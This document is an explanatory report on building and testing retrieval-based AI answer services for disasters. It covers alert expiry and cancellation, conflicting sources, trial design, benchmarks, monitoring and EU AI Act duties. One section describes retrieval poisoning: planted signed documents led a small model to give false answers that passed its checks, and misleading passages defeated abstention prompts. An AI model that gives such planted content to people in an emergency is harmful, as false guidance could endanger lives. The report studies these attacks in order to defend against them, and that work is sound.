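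For facts with one current value, such as whether a shelter is open, a fixed rule is faster than asking a model. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a product that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, and retires the old value when a newer statement gives a different one. Yadav, who works for the vendor, reports that this cut outdated answers from 15–40% to about zero and took about 2.1 seconds, compared with 16–18 seconds for checks that call a language model. The rule depends on consistent names. If one notice refers to "Northfield School" and the next to "the school on North Road", the software could keep both values.

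### What official alerts record

Emergency services have had a standard way to mark outdated warnings since long before language models. *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), maintained by the standards body OASIS, defines a format in which every alert carries labelled fields that software can read. OASIS reports that 90% of the world's population lives in a country with at least one national feed in this format, and another 7% in a country that is developing one. The fields in the next table matter most to a second pass.

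| Field | What it records | What the second pass should do |
|---|---|---|
| status | Whether the alert is actual, an exercise, a test, a draft or a system message | Use only actual alerts |
| msgType | Whether it is a new alert, an update or a cancellation (among other types) | Apply updates and cancellations to earlier alerts |
| references | Which earlier messages it affects | Retire those messages |
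| effective | When the information starts to apply; if blank, the time of sending | Ignore the alert until then |
| expires | When the information stops applying (optional) | Ignore the alert afterwards |
| area | The affected area in words, often with a map shape or code | Test whether the user is inside it |

If the expiry field is blank, the standard lets each recipient decide how long the message stays in effect. A service should set time limits in advance for each type of fact. It might allow 30 minutes for a report of a flooded road and a day for a list of supplies.

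Cancellations need more care, because agencies end alerts in different ways. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for alert publishers, lists three in order of preference: let the alert expire, send an update marked "All Clear", or send a cancellation. Its example is a real message from 5 January 2013 that ended a tsunami warning for parts of British Columbia and Alaska. Software that looks only for "Cancel" or "All Clear" would miss this message, because its type is "Update" and its recommended response is "None".

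This message also expired at the very second the warning centre sent it. Software that deletes expired messages first would throw away the cancellation and could keep the warnings it was meant to end. The order of steps therefore matters:

1. Discard exercises, tests and drafts.
2. Retire every message that a later update or cancellation references.
3. Remove messages that have expired or have not yet taken effect.
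4. Remove messages for other areas. If the user's location is unknown, ask for it.
5. Give the remaining messages to the checker, with a plain statement of when and where each applies.

Ordinary software can do all this in a fraction of a second. It should run the steps again just before releasing an answer, in case a new alert arrived during the check.

People can't always go home when a warning ends. The tsunami message included an instruction to stay out of the danger zone until local officials said it was safe. If a draft reads "The warning is over, so you can return," that message supports the first half and contradicts the second. The word "cancel" is also ambiguous. In its notes on revising the standard, the OASIS committee described a cancellation as closer to revoking a message, but added that agencies widely include an explanation. The system should quote that explanation instead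 of guessing whether the danger has passed or the alert was a mistake.

A phone without a signal can still remove expired alerts. *AWARE* (Melvin and Nguyen, 2025) describes a simulated offline warning app that deletes them whenever it reads or saves a message. But the phone can't receive a cancellation until it reconnects, so the app should show when it last received data.

Shelter lists, route sheets and first-aid guides are often ordinary web pages or PDFs with none of these fields. When a service indexes them, it can label each one with its issuer, area, start and end times, and the document it replaces. Labeling is tedious, but with it the service in the flood example would have recognized last year's route sheet as outdated even before anyone issued the bridge notice.

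### When two sources disagree

Old versions are only one cause of conflict. Two current documents can also disagree because one covers a wider area or comes from a body that doesn't control the fact. A service can settle most of these cases with a fixed order of tests:

1. **Area and time.** Keep only the sources that apply to the user's location now.
2. **Authority.** Of those, prefer the body responsible for this particular fact. Staff should list these bodies in advance, such as the water company for tap water and the roads department for closures.
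3. **Latest version.** If that body has issued several notices, use the one that replaces the others. If none mentions the others, use the latest time of issue, not the time when the software downloaded the page.
4. **No winner.** If responsible bodies still disagree, treat the claim as unresolved, show both notices and alert a person.

Suppose at noon the water company tells everyone in Eastbank to boil tap water. At 3 p.m. the county's flood page describes tap water across the county as safe. At 4 p.m. the company lifts its notice, but only for streets north of the canal. At 5 p.m. someone south of the canal asks whether the water is safe to drink.

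The 4 p.m. notice fails the area test. The county page passes it and is newer than the noon notice, but the county isn't responsible for the water supply. The noon notice still applies, so the user should boil the water. A rule that picked the newest source would have given the wrong answer. For someone north of the canal, the 4 p.m. notice passes the same tests and applies, so the water is safe.

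When the system can't resolve the conflict, it can give the more cautious advice if following it is only a minor inconvenience, as with boiling water. That doesn't work when notices conflict over whether to leave or stay indoors, because either could be fatal. Only a person who can phone both agencies should resolve that conflict.

The order of the tests is a judgment, so a service should try it on its own past notices before relying on it. The tests also depend on correct labels. A typing error in an expiry time could remove the correct notice at the first step, so the system should record every source it rejects and why.

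### When someone has altered a source

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tested what happens when the documents are false. They took 30 questions that the 3B model had answered correctly and installed a validly signed document pack with false information on those topics. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

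The safeguards barely helped. The search-score gate stopped none of the 14 planted answers, and 13 of them passed every check. The entailment checker gave the planted answers an average score of 0.92 out of 1 because the false passages did support them. The test covers one small model and 30 chosen questions, so it doesn't show how often such an attack would work elsewhere.

In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested whether the memory of three small models could expose a false source. With an instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient, the models answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage had been changed to support a wrong answer. A second pass then asked each question without any passages and withheld the answer if the two replies conflicted. This cut the rate to 13.3%, but it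 also discarded many correct answers. If the model had no confident answer from memory, the check accepted the answer from the passages, as would happen with a question about tonight's shelter list.

Protection therefore has to start before a document enters the index.

**Signed documents.** A digital signature lets software confirm that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. On the Raspberry Pi, checking a pack's signature and contents took about 4.5 milliseconds, while preparing its passages for search took almost 29 minutes, so it makes sense for the publisher to prepare and sign the pack and for the device only to verify it. As the 30 questions showed, a signature identifies the signer but doesn't establish that the text is true. A false document will still have a valid signature if an insider signs it or someone signs it with a stolen key.

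The Common Alerting Protocol makes signatures optional, and OASIS forbids software from rejecting a signed alert merely because it can't verify the signature. The software should instead tell the user that verification failed. This makes sense for warnings, since people could die if a real one is dropped. A service could pass on a warning with a missing or unverifiable signature and note that it is unconfirmed, but ask staff to confirm any message that a danger has passed. A false evacuation order can also hurt people, so the service needs to notify staff in both cases.

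**Version control.** The signature on last month's pack is still valid, so a device also has to check whether the pack is current. In tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, checking only signatures and contents let through six of nine faulty packs, including an older version, an expired pack and one signed with a withdrawn key. A fuller check also covered version numbers, expiry dates, withdrawn keys and compatibility with the search software. It stopped all nine and took almost no extra time. In review, they found that their first version of this check had accepted a withdrawn key, so a service should test its own checks with faulty packs too.

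Version numbers can't show that someone is holding back a newer pack. An expiry date eventually can, but only if the device's clock is right. Publishers can keep a full history of changes so staff can see who edited a document and restore the last good version. They can also require a second person to approve changes to drug doses or evacuation routes, but this can delay urgent updates in a fast-moving flood, and the approver may miss an error.

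**A second source under separate control.** For the most dangerous claims, the system can require confirmation from another publisher with its own staff, accounts and data. For example, it might name an escape route only if a roads department's notice matches data from a traffic-control system. Someone planting a false route would then have to alter both. Two web pages that copy the same county database count as one source, even if different agencies run them. Often only one body knows the fact, such as whether a shelter has just filled up, and then the best second check is to phone the building. An offline device can't check a second source, so the publisher has to do it before signing the pack.

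Some false documents will still get through, so the service should record the version of each source it uses in a check. When staff discover a bad document, they can then withdraw it, find the people who relied on it and send them a correction.

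## Test whether the second check helps

A second check takes time and money and loses some right answers, so a service needs to know how much the check helps. Many published tests can't show this. In the tests of SafeMate and of tiered retrieval described earlier, for example, document search alone could explain the gain.

### Four versions of one system

To isolate the second search, a trial can send the same questions to four versions:

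1. **No retrieval.** The model answers from memory.
2. **One pass.** The system searches once, and the model writes an answer from the passages.
3. **Same-passage check.** The system checks version 2's answer against the passages that the first search found.
4. **New-search check.** The system takes the same answer, runs new searches for its claims and for the user's question, and checks it against the old and new passages.

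| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| 2 with 1 | What document search adds |
| 3 with 2 | What checking adds without new evidence |
| 4 with 3 | What the second search adds |
| 4 with 2 | What the whole second pass adds, to set against its full cost |

Versions 2 to 4 should start from the same saved draft, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Versions 3 and 4 also need the same checker and the same rule for releasing answers.

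The trial should also give every search the same documents. In the flood example, the second search could read a live feed that the first could not. If only version 4 has the feed, it may do better because its documents are newer, and connecting the first search to the feed would be a simpler fix. Version 4's checker will receive more passages, so version 3's checker should get the next-best results from the first search until both have the same number.

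People who know the procedures should grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. Planted control answers, like those in the HandsOnAid test, show whether the graders notice dangerous advice.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Harmful errors released | Wrong or missing instructions that could hurt someone, per 1,000 questions asked and per 1,000 answers released |
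| False alarms | Share of right drafts that the check flags |
| Release rate | Share of questions that get an answer without review |
| Completeness | Share of the necessary facts that reach the user, counting a withheld answer as none |
| Latency | The median, and the time that the slowest 5% of answers exceed, both under heavy load |
| Reviewer load | Staff minutes per 1,000 questions, and the longest wait in the queue |

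Here are invented results for 1,000 questions. For simplicity, every draft is either right or harmful.

| Version | Answers released | Right answers withheld | Harmful errors released | Harmful share of released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,000 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Same-passage check | 900 | 70 | 30 | 3.3% |
| New-search check | 858 | 100 | 18 | 2.1% |

The new search looks better, but it also withheld 42 more answers than the same-passage check, which might have done just as well with a stricter threshold. To find out, the service should adjust the thresholds on a separate set of questions until both versions release about the same share of answers, and then compare their errors.

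A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions. If it released only the 200 easiest answers and one was harmful, its error rate would be 0.5%, the lowest so far, but 800 people would get no answer. Counting errors per question asked doesn't solve this, since withholding half of all answers at random would roughly halve that rate. Before the trial, a service should decide how much harm to assign to a wrong answer and to a withheld one, then use those values to compare total harm. In the table, the new search withholds 42 more answers and avoids 12 harmful errors, so it reduces total harm if a harmful error does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a withheld answer (42 ÷ 12).

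### Why the tests must be paired

A paired test uses only the questions where the two versions got different results. Suppose the new-search check stopped 15 harmful answers that the same-passage check released, and released three that the same-passage check stopped, so the number released fell from 30 to 18. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Treating the results as two separate groups of 1,000 questions would raise that figure to about 8%, because differences between easy and hard questions would obscure the effect.

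The versions disagreed on only 18 of the 1,000 questions. At that rate, a pilot with 200 questions would produce three or four disagreements. Four disagreements would all favour the same version by luck one time in eight. It takes at least six, all favouring the same version, to bring that chance below 5%.

Adding difficult questions to a test set produces more disagreements, but the resulting error rate no longer predicts how often the live system will fail. It is better to compare versions on a set with many hard cases and estimate the live failure rate from a separate random sample of real questions.

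### What zero errors can prove

If 3,000 independent answers are tested and none contains a harmful error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the harmful error rate is below about 0.1%. This follows from the rule of three, also used for the audit sizes earlier, which sets the upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* answers contain no harmful errors. The rule works because, if the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful errors in 3,000 answers would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

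At a rate of 0.1%, a service that releases 2,000 answers an hour during a flood would still send out an average of two harmful answers an hour. A single error in the test raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The answers must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 300 questions make 3,000 answers, but if the system tends to fail on all ten or none, they provide little more information than 300 independent answers. Finding no harmful errors then supports an upper limit on the harmful error rate of close to 1%. Each subject needs a separate limit. If only 60 of the 3,000 answers concern choking, finding no harmful errors among them supports a rate below about 5% for choking. If graders notice only two-thirds of harmful errors, finding none in 3,000 independent answers supports a limit of 0.15%, not 0.1%.

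### A benchmark for disaster questions

A service can take some questions and methods from existing benchmarks. *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,000 questions on eight kinds of disaster, including floods, earthquakes, disease outbreaks and armed conflict. Of these, 2,000 are multiple choice and 1,000 need a written answer.

The questions began as search queries such as "flood evacuation route", each matched to a highly relevant passage. A language model turned the queries into full questions and drafted answers. Five researchers with disaster expertise then revised the material, rewriting about 45% of the wrong multiple-choice options and at least 80% of the written reference answers. When people independently answered 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions, they chose the intended answer for 954.

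Twenty models answered under three conditions: with no passages, with only the right passage, and with the right passage and four plausible but unhelpful ones in random order. The last condition imitates an ordinary search that returns five results.

To measure completeness, experts divided the reference answers to 200 written questions into "keypoints", separate facts that a full answer needs. Each reference answer had 4.4 keypoints on average. People then checked which keypoints appeared in each model's answer, whatever its wording. The table shows the average share of keypoints included by five of the models.

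| Model | No passages | Right passage and four others | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.1% | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 79.1% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74.5% | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 72.9% | 69.7% | 89.7% |

The paper says performance falls sharply when the passages are noisy. That fits Gemma-7B, which did worse with the mixed passages than with none, but GPT-5.2 lost only 1.1 points. All these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

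Multiple-choice tests don't measure what a written answer leaves out. When given only the right passage, GPT-5.2 chose the correct option 99.7% of the time, but its written answers left out about one keypoint in twenty. It sometimes dropped quantities such as casualty figures, and in a first-aid answer the missing quantity could be a dose.

DisastQA's conditions with no passages and with mixed passages resemble versions 1 and 2 of the trial. But the mixed passages always include the right one, so DisastQA doesn't test cases where the first search misses it, which is the main reason to search again. A service could adapt the benchmark by leaving the right passage in the corpus but removing it from the first results. It could then use versions 3 and 4 to measure how often a new search finds the passage.

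The keypoint measure also needs to be used with another measure, because it counts only the necessary facts. An answer with every keypoint and one dangerous instruction would score 100%.

### Scores without a reference answer

Writing reference answers takes expert time. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, tried to do without them. They generated 1,412 questions from templates, on seven natural hazards and for 40 professions such as transport planner and hydraulic engineer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 answered from retrieved research abstracts, and the team scored the answers in four main ways:

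- **Specificity:** whether the answer gives the hazard, place, time and intensity, and the abstracts support those details.
- **Robustness:** whether the answer stays the same when the question has new wording, and changes when it names a different hazard or place.
- **Relevance:** whether a model that sees only the answer can guess a question close to the original.
- **Context use:** how much less likely the answer becomes when one retrieved claim is removed.

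Robustness is the most useful of these for an emergency service. If someone replaces "Riverside" with "Eastbank" and the evacuation advice doesn't change, staff should find out why. Gemini's answers changed less than GPT-4o's after such substitutions, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's more generic advice. But they compared answers by similarity of meaning, which can miss a dropped "not", so an emergency test should compare the actual instructions.

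The specificity score rewards vagueness. It gives the hazard a weight of 0.6, the place 0.2, and time and intensity 0.1 each, and excludes any detail the answer doesn't mention. An answer that names the right hazard and an unsupported place, but no time or intensity, scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Without the place, it would score 0.6/0.6, or 1. The score also measures whether the sources support an answer, not whether the answer is true.

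Time was the hardest detail to grade. In a test with 50 answers, pairs of human annotators agreed in 92% of their judgments about the hazard and 86% about the place, but only 52% about the time. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that the sources did not give. The annotators accepted it because it stated a time, one model labelled the question of support as not applicable, and another rejected the answer. An emergency trial needs a written rule for such cases before grading starts, because many of its answers depend on a deadline or opening time.

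### When the labels change instead of the answers

The November 2025 experiment in *Beyond Component Strength* shows how testing parts separately can go wrong. The starting system searched 57 documents, wrote an answer and used one model to check the answer's claims. The experiment added three parts, first separately and then together: a web search when local results scored poorly, a second checking model, and thresholds that varied with the question's difficulty.

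| System | Questions | Recorded as declined | Recorded as hallucinated | Average latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 25 | 40% | 0% | 5.2 s |
| With web search | 25 | 40% | 0% | 6.0 s |
| With second checker | 25 | 0% | 40% | 7.5 s |
| With varying thresholds | 25 | 40% | 0% | 8.7 s |
| With all three | 50 | 2% | 40% | 23.4 s |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the parts achieve nothing alone but cut refusals by 95% together. With the second checker, the system gave the same ten "I don't have enough information" replies as before, but recorded them as unsupported claims instead of refusals. No new hallucinations had occurred. The last row also has few refusals and many supposed hallucinations, so relabelling could explain much of that result too.

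The last row also covers different questions. Half of its 50 questions were attacks that the system should have refused, such as demands to reveal its hidden instructions. A true refusal rate of 2% would mean that it refused at most one of them, but elsewhere the paper reports that it refused 34% of attacks, which would be eight or nine out of 25. The latency is also hard to interpret, because the full system was running two extra tools to measure hallucination.

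A service can avoid these problems by giving every version the same questions, stopping the response timer before any other measurement begins, and having people read the replies. It should record what the user received (an answer, a refusal or a fallback message) separately from whether the content was right.

### Questions that emergencies produce

DisastQA is only in English, and SCORE's templates read like requests from a planning office. People in a flood write differently and may be wrong about the situation. A test set needs questions like these, again based on the invented flood:

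| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Panicked wording | "waters comin in cant get dad upstairs" | Gives the emergency number and immediate safety steps before any shelter list |
| Another language | Is Mill Bridge open? (in Spanish) | Gives the same status and time as the English answer |
| Changing fact | Can I cross Mill Bridge? (at 4.30 and 4.50 p.m.) | Reports the closure at 4.50, after the 4.40 notice |
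| False premise | Which door do I use at the library shelter? | Explains that the county's list has no library shelter |
| No published answer | Can the shelter keep insulin cold? | Reports the gap and gives a number to call |

Staff can test how the system handles changing facts by replaying the notices from a past disaster. They feed the original notices to the system in order, ask the same questions at several points, and grade each answer against what officials had published by then. The replay should include late corrections and cancelled warnings.

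Fluent speakers who know the local terms should write or check the test questions in other languages. A machine translation of a tidy English question won't contain the abbreviations and mixed languages that people use in messages. Results for each language should stay separate, since a good average can hide failures in a language with few test questions.

### Run it unseen, then keep watching

After the trial, the system can run in the background while staff answer live questions as usual. It receives the same questions, with personal details removed, and stores its answers. Staff shouldn't see these before writing their own, or the two sets won't be independent. An expert then compares each pair of answers with the sources, because staff make mistakes too.

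This stage shows how people ask questions and how long the system takes to answer them under real traffic. It can't show whether people would understand the answers or act on them, so the service also needs exercises with volunteers to test that. At 40 questions a day, collecting 3,000 takes 75 days. A dry season may contain no floods, so the service still needs replays and load tests.

After launch, monitoring has to include answers that passed the check. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, staff who read only the flagged ones would never see the 100 wrong answers that the system released. Staff can find such errors by reading a random sample of answers each week, plus extra answers on dangerous subjects. But finding no errors in a week's random sample of 100 suggests only that the error rate is below about 3%, so random samples will be slow to reveal rare errors.

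Staff can spot problems faster if the system answers a few test questions with known answers every hour and alerts them when one fails. They should also investigate a sudden change in the share of flagged answers, empty searches or slow replies, though the cause may turn out to be a new kind of question. Users need an easy way to report mistakes, and staff should trace each confirmed mistake to the search, the checker, the source or the release rule.

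The service should repeat its fixed tests whenever the language model, checker, instructions or search index changes. It can run a shorter set after routine document updates. It should also decide in advance when to switch to approved messages. One confirmed harmful answer about chest compressions may be enough to switch for that subject, while AI answers about parking can continue.

### What the EU AI Act requires

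For some emergency uses, monitoring will become a legal duty in the European Union. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) quote the relevant part of the AI Act. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is to:

- evaluate and classify emergency calls
- dispatch emergency first response services, such as police, firefighters and medical aid, or set their priority
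- triage patients in emergency healthcare

The draft suggests that emergency calls can include text messages and video. Its high-risk examples include software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker judge how serious it is, and a chatbot that assesses how urgent a mental health crisis is. Software that transcribes calls, trains responders, or forecasts disasters without deciding where to send help is not in the high-risk class.

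A chatbot that only gives the public information about shelters or roads is in neither list of examples, and nothing in the wording covers it, so it is probably not high-risk under this clause. That could change if the chatbot also ranks messages by urgency or alerts an ambulance service. Adding a second check doesn't change the classification, which depends on the system's intended use. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

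The high-risk rules for these uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed the rules from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

*How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), outlines the duties, which include managing risks, using suitable data, keeping records, maintaining human oversight and monitoring the system after launch. Public bodies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. The amended law, on EUR-Lex, requires the technical documentation to include a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template.

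A public information chatbot still has to meet the Act's transparency rules, which lawmakers did not postpone in the same way. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duty to inform users has applied since 2 August 2026, so people asking about a shelter must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, including text.
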